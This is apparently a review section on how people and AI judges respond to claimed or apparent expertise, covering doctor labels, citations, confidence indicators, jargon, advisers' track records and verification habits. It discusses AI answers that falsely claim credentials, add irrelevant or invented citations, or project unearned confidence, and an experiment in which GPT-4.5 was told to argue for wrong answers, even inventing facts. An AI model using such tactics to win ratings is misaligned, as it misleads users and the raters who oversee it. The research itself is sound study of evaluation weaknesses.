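### Experts who use or check AI

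Companies that use AI to give medical advice may say that a doctor reviews it. This claim refers to a real credential and may be true. If people value the doctor's expertise, they should rate AI advice higher when they are told a doctor reviewed it.

Reis and colleagues found that people rated an AI-supported chatbot's replies as no more reliable or empathetic when the replies were labeled as revised and supplemented by a licensed doctor than when they were labeled as coming from the chatbot alone. The label mentioning the doctor was also the closest to the truth. The German vaccination experiment had a similar result. A joint argument from STIKO and ChatGPT did worse than one from STIKO alone, and not significantly better than one from ChatGPT alone. The main exception was people with high trust in STIKO, who found the joint argument stronger than ChatGPT's.

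People can think less of a doctor for using AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a physician. Some learned that the physician used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

| Stated use of AI | Competence | Trustworthiness | Willingness to make an appointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 3.61 |
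| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.15 |

All three uses lowered all three ratings significantly. The result for administration is the most informative, because using AI for paperwork has little bearing on whether a doctor's medical advice is right. People seem to have reacted to the mention of AI as well as to what the AI did.

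So a good part of the gap between physician and chatbot labels is probably a penalty for AI. That penalty matters less when paid raters compare two chatbot answers, because they know both came from AI and would mark both down. A claim of expertise in only one of the answers could still affect their choice.

### When the system makes the claim itself

A claim of expertise made in the answer itself differs from these labels because readers may not separate it from the advice. None of the label experiments compared copies of an AI answer with and without a phrase such as "As a clinical pharmacologist".

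Dr. Kerry comes closest to a self-claim of expertise, since the title belonged to the chatbot and not to a person, but Sen and Lee did not test the same chatbot without its title. The financial experiment also comes close, because the planner-style advice was written in the first person with what Kapadia and colleagues call "mild" professional authority. People preferred it to AI-style advice even without a label. But the two styles also differed in tone, structure and reasoning, so the hint of authority may not have caused the preference.

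The results for labels suggest different predictions depending on whether readers know that an AI system wrote the answer. If they don't, "As a clinical pharmacologist" looks to them like a human expert's claim, and it might work like a physician's label or like the "Dr." that made social media posts more credible in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

A reader who knows that an AI wrote the answer also knows that the claim is false. They may take it as a sign that the system is unreliable, or as a figure of speech meaning the answer draws on pharmacology. A claim such as "I was trained on clinical guidelines" could be true, but it resembles the description of the AI nurse, which did not help on average. Raters and leaderboard voters know that they are judging AI systems, so an AI's claims about its own expertise may influence them less than they would influence someone who finds the same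 text on a website.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would collect pairs of AI answers to medical questions, one right and one wrong. They would first confirm that laypeople who see no labels choose the right answer only about half the time, which would indicate that they can't verify the answers. They would then add a statement in which the AI claims expertise to one randomly chosen answer in each pair, and ask new participants which answer is better.

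The coin toss removes the effect of every other difference between the answers. Suppose the self-claim has no effect, and people choose answer A over answer B with probability p. The claim is on A half the time and on B half the time, so the probability that they choose the answer with the claim is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. Any reliable departure from 50% must therefore come from the claim.

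Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 780 independent comparisons, given the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level. Researchers should vary whether participants know that both answers come from AI systems, and whether the claim of expertise is a false human credential or a statement about training. Testing all four combinations would take about 3,100 comparisons, and more if each person judged several pairs.

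The researchers could use the same data to measure how much harm the claims do, by comparing how often people choose the wrong answer when it carries the claim with how often they choose it when neither answer does. They could also run the experiment with pharmacists, who can check the answers and have less reason to rely on the claim.

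## Do answers that merely sound expert get higher ratings?

An answer can sound expert without a label such as "As a clinical pharmacologist". A reply to the ibuprofen question might cite three journal articles, state flatly that the combination is dangerous and mention "attenuated antihypertensive efficacy". In the financial experiment, people preferred the planner-style advice when it had no label, but it differed in many such features at once, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered. Studies of single features suggest that citations raise human ratings most reliably. Signs of confidence make a small difference, and jargon seems to raise reward models' scores more than human ratings.

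### Citations that don't support the claim

Chatbots that search the web usually attach numbered links to their claims. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on such answers from visitors to a public leaderboard that hid the systems' names. The researchers then used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate how closely the votes followed various features of the replies. The model gives each system a strength s, and the probability that a voter prefers system A's reply to system B's is

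1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz)),

where z is the difference between the replies in some feature, such as the number of citations, and γ measures how strongly votes follow that feature. For the number of citations, γ was 0.209. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, which is the usual scaling, a reply that is one unit ahead on citations would beat a reply from an equally strong system about 55% of the time.

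Miroyan and colleagues also had an AI system compare claims in about 800 conversations with the web pages cited for them. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis for a leaderboard based on scientific questions, where 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, cast more than 20,000 votes in total. The table gives the estimates of γ from both analyses.

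| Feature of the reply | Public voters | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.141 |

Public voters favoured replies with irrelevant citations almost as much as replies with supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect on their votes. Researchers rewarded supporting citations and penalised irrelevant and contradictory ones by about the same amount.

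This is what we would expect if people reward the mere presence of citations when they can't or don't check them. A researcher asking about their own field may already know the cited papers. But the two leaderboards also differ in other ways. The researchers had an hour's training, and both systems in each of their comparisons worked from the same retrieved passages. The public results are also only correlations, so replies with many irrelevant citations may have been better or more thorough in ways the analysis missed.

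Public voters tended to favour replies that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote slightly against those that cited Wikipedia. This suggests that citations don't work purely as marks of authority, since an encyclopedia should then help more than a TikTok video. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the rejected replies and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too out of date for news.

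More citations are not always better, even for people who value them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of a reply's citations that go to each source. Four citations have an entropy of 2 if they go to four different papers and 0 if they all go to one.

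A reply one standard deviation ahead on diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one ahead on the number of citations was 3.5 points less likely. This doesn't really conflict with the small positive figure in the table, because once diversity is held fixed, extra citations will often repeat the same sources, which adds clutter and little evidence.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhDs. These annotators also penalised replies by 10.1 points when the numbered citations did not match the reference list, a fault that a careful reader can spot without knowing the subject.

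### Adding citations to the same answer

Experimenters can test the effect of citations more directly by adding them to answers. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) gave human and AI judges answers with fake references. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) ran a similar test with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The experiment randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations, which were either web pages that a search engine had found for the answer or pages taken from other participants' questions.

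The chatbot wrote every answer before the experimenters added any citations, so the citations could not have improved the text. People still trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. The effect was small, since the published test implies that the number of citations explained only about 0.7% of the variation in trust. It is also somewhat less certain than it looks, because the test seems to treat roughly 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten.

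Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, even though participants rarely checked them. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. But 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one, and someone who found an irrelevant citation might well have distrusted the remaining answers too.

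*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) supports the main result with a much larger, preregistered experiment on a representative US sample. Reference links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented.

AI judges also respond to citations, but not always as people do. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges that could not open the cited sources. On the researchers' comparisons, all four rewarded diverse citations more than human voters did. A reply whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's was 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win with the AI judges, but only 1.8 points more likely with the human voters. On the smaller set, none of the AI judges penalised mismatched references as strongly as people did.

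Hou and colleagues then altered only the reference lists. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones made all four judges less likely to choose the reply. But random past years lowered a reply's chances more than future years did, even though future years are plainly impossible. A judge checking whether the references were real should have penalized the future years more. Perhaps the random past years made the research look out of date.

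### Confidence that has nothing to do with accuracy

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested signs of confidence on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some were shown a correct answer and others an incorrect one. Most also saw an indicator of confidence or sources, such as "high confidence", "85%" or a row of source icons.

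In one version, the wording expressed the confidence. The confident answer about the plant said that plant experts agreed on the advice, and the less confident one suggested checking it with a gardening resource.

The table shows how accurate people thought the answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before they learned whether it was right. It covers only people who saw a confidence indicator.

| Comparison | Higher | Lower | Gap |
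| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High or low confidence | 3.77 | 3.62 | 0.15 |
| Correct or incorrect answer | 3.77 | 3.62 | 0.15 |

Stated confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both differences in ratings were small, at about 0.16 standard deviations, which means a random rating from the higher-rated group has a 55% chance of exceeding one from the other group. There was no sign that high confidence raised ratings more for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

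Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer was right. The type of indicator no longer affected trust, and correctness now had a very large effect (d = 1.94, or about 91%). This doesn't show that correctness outweighs confidence for evaluators who can't verify an answer, because these participants had just been told whether it was right. Before that, they gave the wrong answers an average of 3.62 out of 5, although one recommended starting labetalol at five times the correct dose and another got Newton's second law wrong.

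In this experiment, "high confidence" appeared no more often on right answers than on wrong ones, so any influence it had was bias. Participants couldn't have known this, and it would be reasonable to assume that a company would only print "high confidence" on answers it had tested. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed went further and took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

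The experiment is weaker evidence about confident tone, because three of its four ways of showing confidence appeared outside the answer and the fourth came with source icons. The gap in ratings also doesn't show whether high confidence raised them or low confidence lowered them. A warning to double-check the advice gives people an obvious reason to rate it lower, and ratings with confidence indicators often did not differ from ratings without any.

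### Explanations of where an answer came from

Labels can also give readers information they could not get from the answer itself. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), crowd workers chose which of two AI answers to the same question they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant documents and covered the topic well, while the other drew on partly relevant documents or only on what the model had learned in training. Workers then chose again after seeing a truthful explanation of each answer, such as a list of supporting passages or a statement that the answer had no traceable origin.

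Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them. In the other comparisons, they preferred the worse answer or had no preference. Their written comments suggest that, without explanations, they often liked the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and that specific examples made an answer seem more trustworthy whether or not the examples were accurate.

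The improvement is large, but the explanations came close to showing workers which answer to choose. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Łajewska and Balog also never tested a false explanation. A chatbot that invents an answer could also invent a list of supporting passages, and the workers might have believed that too.

### Jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked for jargon in 2,500 preference comparisons from a widely used set of training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. They chose answers with lists over answers without them 65.5% of the time.

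An answer with jargon may also be better in other ways, for instance because its writer knew more. To isolate the effect of jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 everyday questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each in more technical language. They then had the model rewrite the technical version in plainer language and compared the two rewrites, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

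Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Jargon was less closely linked to human preference in these pairs than in the training data, so people may have chosen the original answers for something else that came with the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that the jargon may have been more noticeable once they had isolated it.

Reward models trained on the same data favoured the technical versions much more than people did. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, so they predicted which version people would like less accurately than a coin toss would. The models had apparently amplified a slight tendency in the raters' choices.

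The result for people seems to conflict with Eriksson's finding that a meaningless equation raised ratings of research abstracts, but the readers in the two cases had different expectations. Someone who asks why exercise is healthy can tell that "hemodynamic homeostasis" makes the answer harder to read. Eriksson's raters were judging the quality of research, where they expected mathematics and may have blamed themselves for not following it. An evaluator who asks about a drug interaction is somewhere between these cases, and jargon may help that answer more than it helps answers to everyday questions.

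Specialists may have better reasons than laypeople to like technical language. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving the top system on their leaderboard and listed precise professional terminology among its strengths. They also found that misunderstood terms were a common fault in answers that researchers had rejected or that came from a top system and lost. A researcher who knows what a term means can catch an answer that misuses it, while a layperson who sees the same term in both answers can't tell which one uses it correctly.

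### Sounding like a familiar doctor

Whether an answer sounds professional also depends on which professionals the evaluator knows. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied this at a large campus in Bangalore, India, whose staff ranged from researchers to cleaners and drivers. They showed 100 people pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. The two chatbots asked similar questions and gave the same diagnosis, but one then followed clinical guidelines while the other prescribed what many local doctors would, such as antibiotics for the cold or an injection for the headache.

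A narrow majority (54%) chose the chatbot that prescribed like a local doctor in at least two of the three cases, but that majority could easily be due to chance. The gap by education was much larger, with 72% of people who had not gone beyond grade 12 preferring that chatbot, compared with 36% of those with a degree.

The chatbots recommended different treatments, so the study did not test style alone, and many participants believed that antibiotics and injections worked. But some also described the prescribing chatbot as smarter, more human or more empathetic, even though the conversations were otherwise equivalent and the researchers had swapped them between the chatbots for different participants. One participant said it sounded like a doctor because it named "a big medicine". Another complained that the guideline-following chatbot did not seem serious because it offered the patient options,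 unlike a typical Indian doctor.

Raghunath and colleagues then showed 100 new people the same prescribing chatbot beside a second one that gave the guideline treatment with a short explanation. For the cold, the second chatbot added that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. The guideline treatment was preferred by 85%, compared with 46% in the first group. Some still preferred the prescribing chatbot because it was brief, and one said that doctors in India have no time to discuss alternatives.

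The true explanation seems to have helped a great deal. But as in the study by Łajewska and Balog, nobody saw a persuasive explanation for the worse answer. For example, a chatbot could have said that antibiotics would keep the cold from turning into pneumonia. Several participants already believed that antibiotics help with viral illnesses, so they might have found this as convincing as the true explanation.

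### Which features are hard to fake?

A familiar professional manner is weak evidence of good advice, even from a human professional. Raghunath and colleagues cite a study in urban India in which up to 45% of prescriptions did not follow standard treatment recommendations. A chatbot that talks like the average doctor may also copy that doctor's mistakes. It is also easy for a chatbot to be brief and directive, or to use a long medical word.

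An AI's stated confidence can be useful evidence if someone has tested its accuracy. A developer could check whether answers marked "85%" are right about 85% of the time and publish the results. The user sees the same number whether or not the developer has done this, so the user can't tell from the number alone whether it is reliable.

A citation is different because the evaluator can check it. Any chatbot can add a link, but it can't make an existing paper support a false claim. This discourages bad citations only if people check them. As with a false credential, whether a bad citation is worth the risk depends on the chance of being caught. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked citations on about 10% of answers. Even if every check exposed a bad citation, bad citations would be worth the risk unless the loss from being caught were more than about ten times the gain from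 being believed.

Precise details can also be useful evidence, since they make an answer easier to prove wrong. The incorrect labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, when the usual dose is 100 mg. A reader who looked up the drug could have caught the mistake in a minute, but to a reader who didn't, 500 mg would have looked as precise as 100 mg.

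## Does using an AI system correct misplaced trust in it?

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged answers from a source they had never dealt with. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen hundreds of its answers, which should be better evidence of its quality than a label or a confident tone. Learning from those answers might correct a false impression of expertise within weeks, but only if people find out which answers were right. They often don't when they can't verify the answers.

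### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that participants did no better than guessing (49% correct in the first two experiments).

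Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, even by making things up. In the first four conversations, called intro trials, it built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. To measure the effect of that record, the researchers had the adviser disagree with each participant's original answer in the fifth conversation, the final trial, and counted how many participants switched.

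Some participants got feedback, which showed them the right answer after each conversation. The others had to judge the adviser for themselves. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer in the final trial.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had been right 4 times out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
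| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people received feedback, they followed an adviser with a perfect record much more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong adviser even persuaded more people than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

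Switching was much more common in Experiments 1 and 2 than in Experiment 3 because their final question was one the participant felt unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so switching meant giving up a right answer. Experiment 3 also randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so a difference between their results could have come from differences between the participants.

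Even with feedback, people corrected their trust only partly. In Experiment 1, 61% switched to the answer of an adviser they had just seen get all four questions wrong. An adviser that guessed would do that badly only one time in 16, so the adviser's disagreement was, if anything, a reason to keep the original answer. Some people would have switched anyway because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues calculated this chance rate as (1 − c)/2, where c is confidence from 0 to 1, so someone who is certain never switches by chance and someone with no idea switches half the time. Average confidence was 0.21, which gives a chance rate of about 40%.

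### When a good record misleads

The adviser in Experiment 3 was wrong in every final trial, regardless of its earlier record. The 67% who followed it after four right answers therefore gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of.

Deferring to the adviser was a reasonable bet, although it lost because the researchers had arranged it that way. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a participant thinks that an adviser with four right answers out of four has a five in six chance of being right again, and that their own confident answers are right 55% of the time. If the two disagree, and their errors are independent, the adviser is right with probability (5/6 × 0.45) / (5/6 × 0.45 + 1/6 × 0.55), or about 80%.

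The feedback was also unusually clear. Participants had answered two of the intro questions correctly and two incorrectly, so the always-right adviser disagreed with them only when they were wrong, and the always-wrong adviser only when they were right. Participants who saw the correct answers could learn within minutes whether they or the adviser was usually right when they disagreed. People rarely learn this so quickly from ordinary chatbot use.

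People seem to respond to an adviser's track record even without a conversation. Some groups in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message from an "LLM Assistant" naming an answer. With feedback, 25% followed the assistant in the final trials if its earlier messages had always been right, and 6% did if they had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Overall, conversations persuaded more people than one-line messages (42% against 17%), although every explanation in the final trials was for a wrong answer.

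### Doubts that people don't act on

Participants without feedback sometimes noticed that something was wrong. The intro trials of Experiment 2 used questions they had answered confidently. In these trials, participants changed their minds 83% of the time when the always-right adviser disagreed with them, and 53% of the time when the always-wrong adviser did. Afterwards, they estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes, yet they followed both about equally often on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

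People who got feedback did not always act on their doubts either. In Experiment 1, most participants followed an adviser that was always wrong, then gave it 2.5 out of 7 when rating how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely reasons for its wrong answers (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had told it to mislead them and it could have answered correctly. Someone who mistakes deception for ignorance may keep trusting the system on subjects where it is more capable.

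Earlier research with human advisers was more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people could learn how good an adviser was without feedback when the advice was a date. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can tell that an adviser who dates the signing of the US Constitution to 1450 is unreliable. A choice between two answers doesn't provide that kind of clue, and a chatbot can make an implausible answer sound reasonable by explaining it.

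An evaluator without feedback can also count how often a chatbot agrees with them, but this helps them judge its accuracy only if they know something about the subject. Suppose the evaluator answers a share q of yes-or-no questions correctly, the chatbot answers a share a correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on a share qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) of the questions. If the evaluator is guessing, q is 0.5, and they will agree half the time however accurate the chatbot is.

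When people get no feedback on a chatbot's answers, experience with it is most useful to those who hardly need its help. An evaluator who is right 60% of the time will agree on 58% of questions with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and on 50% with one that guesses. They would need about 300 questions to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time will agree with the better chatbot on 82% of questions, and would need only about 17 questions to have the same chance.

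### AI advisers and human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. The participants were adults in the United States, recruited online, and 263 of them received advice. The human advisers were other participants, who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Nobody told the people receiving advice whether their adviser was human or AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 later identified it as AI.

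A good record raised trust in GPT-5 much more than trust in human advisers. In the final trial, 90% of participants switched to GPT-5's answer if the model had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers' poor explanations may have offset their record of right answers. Even when arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Feedback confirmed that such advisers had the right answer, but their reasoning gave listeners little reason to expect their next answer to be right. They were also untrained people defending answers they had not chosen, so the result is a poor guide to how people would treat a pharmacologist with a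 perfect record.

GPT-5 was persuasive before it had a track record. When it disagreed with people in their first conversation, 83% switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. After it had given four right answers, the figure was 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. That comparison understates the gain, because GPT-5 was more often right in the first trials than in the final ones. In a fairer comparison that Jones and colleagues had not planned, the figure rose from 74% to 90%. In both comparisons, trust in GPT-5 started high and had more room to fall than to rise. Some of that trust may have come from the reputation of chatbots and some from the quality of GPT-5's arguments, but the experiment can't separate the two.

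These experiments are good evidence about short reasoning puzzles, but the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes from psychology students at one American university. Experiment 4 had a broader sample but no group without feedback. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting, and they earned nothing extra for being right.

Jones and colleagues also did not vary whether the adviser claimed any expertise. A claim such as "As a clinical pharmacologist" might make people slower to learn from an adviser's mistakes, or might make each mistake more damaging. The nearest evidence is that the AI advisers succeeded less often in conversations where they appealed to authority, but this link was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for their other tactics.

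### Models described as better or worse than they are

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether using a model corrects the expectations that a company's description of it can create. They had 162 adults in the United States work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Beforehand, a web page introduced the model by name, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. One third of participants saw an accurate page, one third saw the page of a stronger model (the "oversold" group), and one third saw that of a weaker model (the "undersold" group).

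The page makes a claim about what a system can do and contains no credential. Unlike the "AI nurse" description, it seems to have had a clear effect at first. The oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, and the undersold group at 4.79. The effect size is 0.66, which means a random oversold participant has about a 68% chance of giving the higher rating. Participants may already have heard that GPT-5 was better than GPT-3.5, whereas the AI nurse had no reputation. (One sentence in the paper places these first ratings before the web page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap. This is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the page.)

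After the three tasks, ratings had fallen in the oversold group and risen in the undersold group. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. However, they test the gap statistically only before use, and neither the paper nor its appendix gives the two groups' average ratings after use. The narrowing is well supported, but the remaining gap could be due to chance.

The groups also used different models. Two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest models and none used the strongest, while two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest and none used the weakest. If people had rated only what they experienced, the undersold group should have given higher final ratings. If the oversold group's ratings were still higher, or even equal, that would suggest that the page had a lasting influence. The clearest test would compare the final ratings of people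 who used the same model after seeing different pages.

The description may also have affected how much people relied on the model. On the task with funny phrases, the oversold group's entries were about twice as close to the model's own wording as the undersold group's (0.32 against 0.17 on a scale where 1 is identical). This looks like deference, but the groups also used different models, which could explain some of it. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

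Morabito and colleagues then tested what predicted changes in participants' impressions of a model, using two measures of impression. Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted the change on both measures (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50), as did how much more confident the participant had become in doing the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the participant's work did not predict the change on either measure (−0.01 and 0.11).

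These results don't show that people ignored quality. "It met my expectations" means nearly the same as "my impression went up or stayed the same", so a strong link between them is unsurprising. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores matched the average of three human raters only loosely (a correlation of 0.30, about the same as between one human rater and another). Such a noisy measure could hide a real link between quality and people's impressions. The coefficient of 0.11 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.26.

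It is still plausible that people with no better measure judge a model by how the work felt. No one told participants how good their picture or phrases were, so they were in much the same position as the groups without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### Who checks a chatbot's answers?

People can get their own feedback on an AI's answer by looking it up. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is a study of how often people do this. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right for three of the six. A browser extension recorded which other pages people opened.

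Most people either checked outside sources for every question or never did. Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI page for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and the other 54 opened one for only some questions. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so the wrong answers evidently did not look suspicious. They opened more outside pages when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this judgement was a poor guide because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

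Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more checked the answers less. But the researchers measured trust only after the task, so some people may have lost trust because their checks had turned up mistakes. The participants also knew about the browser extension and had a web search button below each answer. Both may have made them check more than they would at home.

Opening ordinary web pages to check the chatbot's answers did not predict whether someone's final answer was right. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search could easily have seemed to confirm a mistake. Consulting other AI tools did predict higher accuracy, but the link was clear only when the chatbot was right. Those tools may have reassured people about correct answers more than they helped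 them notice wrong ones.

People's own reports give a different picture. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly young students who used chatbots every day. About 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. 68% said they always verify factual content, and 52% said they always verify numbers. Many traced their doubts to mistakes they had caught, especially wrong calculations and invented references, which are among the easiest to check.

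Trust and reported checking were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.01). Pyae argues that checking is a routine habit, much like proofreading, and some respondents described it that way. But the survey measured trust and checking with only one question each, and leaving out five people who had given the same response to every item changed the correlation to −0.12. The survey rules out a strong link between trust and checking, but a modest one is still possible.

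The two studies involved different people and tasks, so the gap between them doesn't prove that people exaggerate how much they check. The citation experiment by Ding and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that they do, because people inspected the sources of only about 10% of the answers that included them. Someone can also sincerely say that they double-check chatbots while thinking of the few answers that worried them.

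### Feedback that could correct trust

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that using a system corrects misplaced trust only if people learn whether particular answers were right, and learn it soon enough to connect the result with the system that gave them. This feedback also has to come from a source other than the chatbot, because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer can also confirm it, as ChatGPT did with the court cases it invented.

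When code fails to run, the user learns at once that something is wrong, but feedback on many other answers comes late or is hard to interpret. Diet or pension advice may take years to prove wrong. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether the chatbot's cover letter was to blame. Users may never get clear feedback on answers about history, politics or how to handle a quarrel.

The person with the ibuprofen question sees what happens after taking the tablets, though feeling fine is weak evidence that the answer was right. A paid rater who chooses between the two answers doesn't learn the result unless someone reports back.

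Other people can supply the missing feedback. An employer could add questions that specialists have already answered to raters' work, then show raters how well they did on them. People also seem to use accuracy figures. In a 2019 experiment that Morabito and colleagues cite, Ming Yin and colleagues found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed.

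This feedback would mostly concern questions that someone can check. If an AI system is less accurate on questions that no one can check, a good record on the checkable ones could make people more willing to accept its mistakes, as it did in the final trial of Experiment 3.

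## Do AI judges defer to claimed expertise too?

Many of the AI judges that researchers have tested also defer to claimed expertise. They change their verdicts when a label or endorsement credits one of the answers to an expert, even though the answers stay the same. The size of the effect varies widely between models and tasks. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

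### Swapping the label between two answers

To measure the effect, an experimenter shows a judge a question and two answers, one labeled, for example, as written by a human expert and the other as coming from an unknown source. The experimenter then swaps the labels and asks again. A judge that goes only by content will choose the same answer both times.

Suppose a judge sees each pair of answers twice, with the expert label on a different answer each time. It picks the labelled answer both times on a share f of the pairs, the unlabelled answer both times on a share g, and the same answer both times on the rest. The share of verdicts that change is f + g. The net shift towards the label is f − g, which equals the first answer's win rate when it has the label minus its win rate when the second answer has it. If f is 30% and g is 12%, 42% of verdicts change but the net shift is 18 points.

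The net shift is the better measure of deference because random changes in verdict should go both ways about equally often and so cancel out. It also cancels out any tendency to choose the first answer. Averaged over the two orders, the judge chooses the expert-labelled answer with probability 0.5 + (f − g)/2, so with a net shift of 18 points it chooses that answer 59% of the time.

### An early benchmark with invented citations

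Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six AI judges for twelve biases. To test deference to authority, they had a language model invent a source, such as a book, and cited it in one of two answers. They counted every changed verdict. To measure how often verdicts change without the added citation, they also had each judge compare the unaltered answers a second time.

| Judge | Same verdict after a fake citation | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Gap in points |
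| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |

The test used only 150 pairs, so the last two gaps could easily be due to chance. The rates also don't show whether the changed verdicts favoured the answer with the citation, but the judges' written reasons sometimes counted a fake citation in an answer's favour. Invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented books and quotations.

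### What the word "expert" adds

A citation is part of an answer, and a real one can improve it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) instead tested labels placed outside the answers. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short creative texts. The six judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, all of which newer models have superseded.

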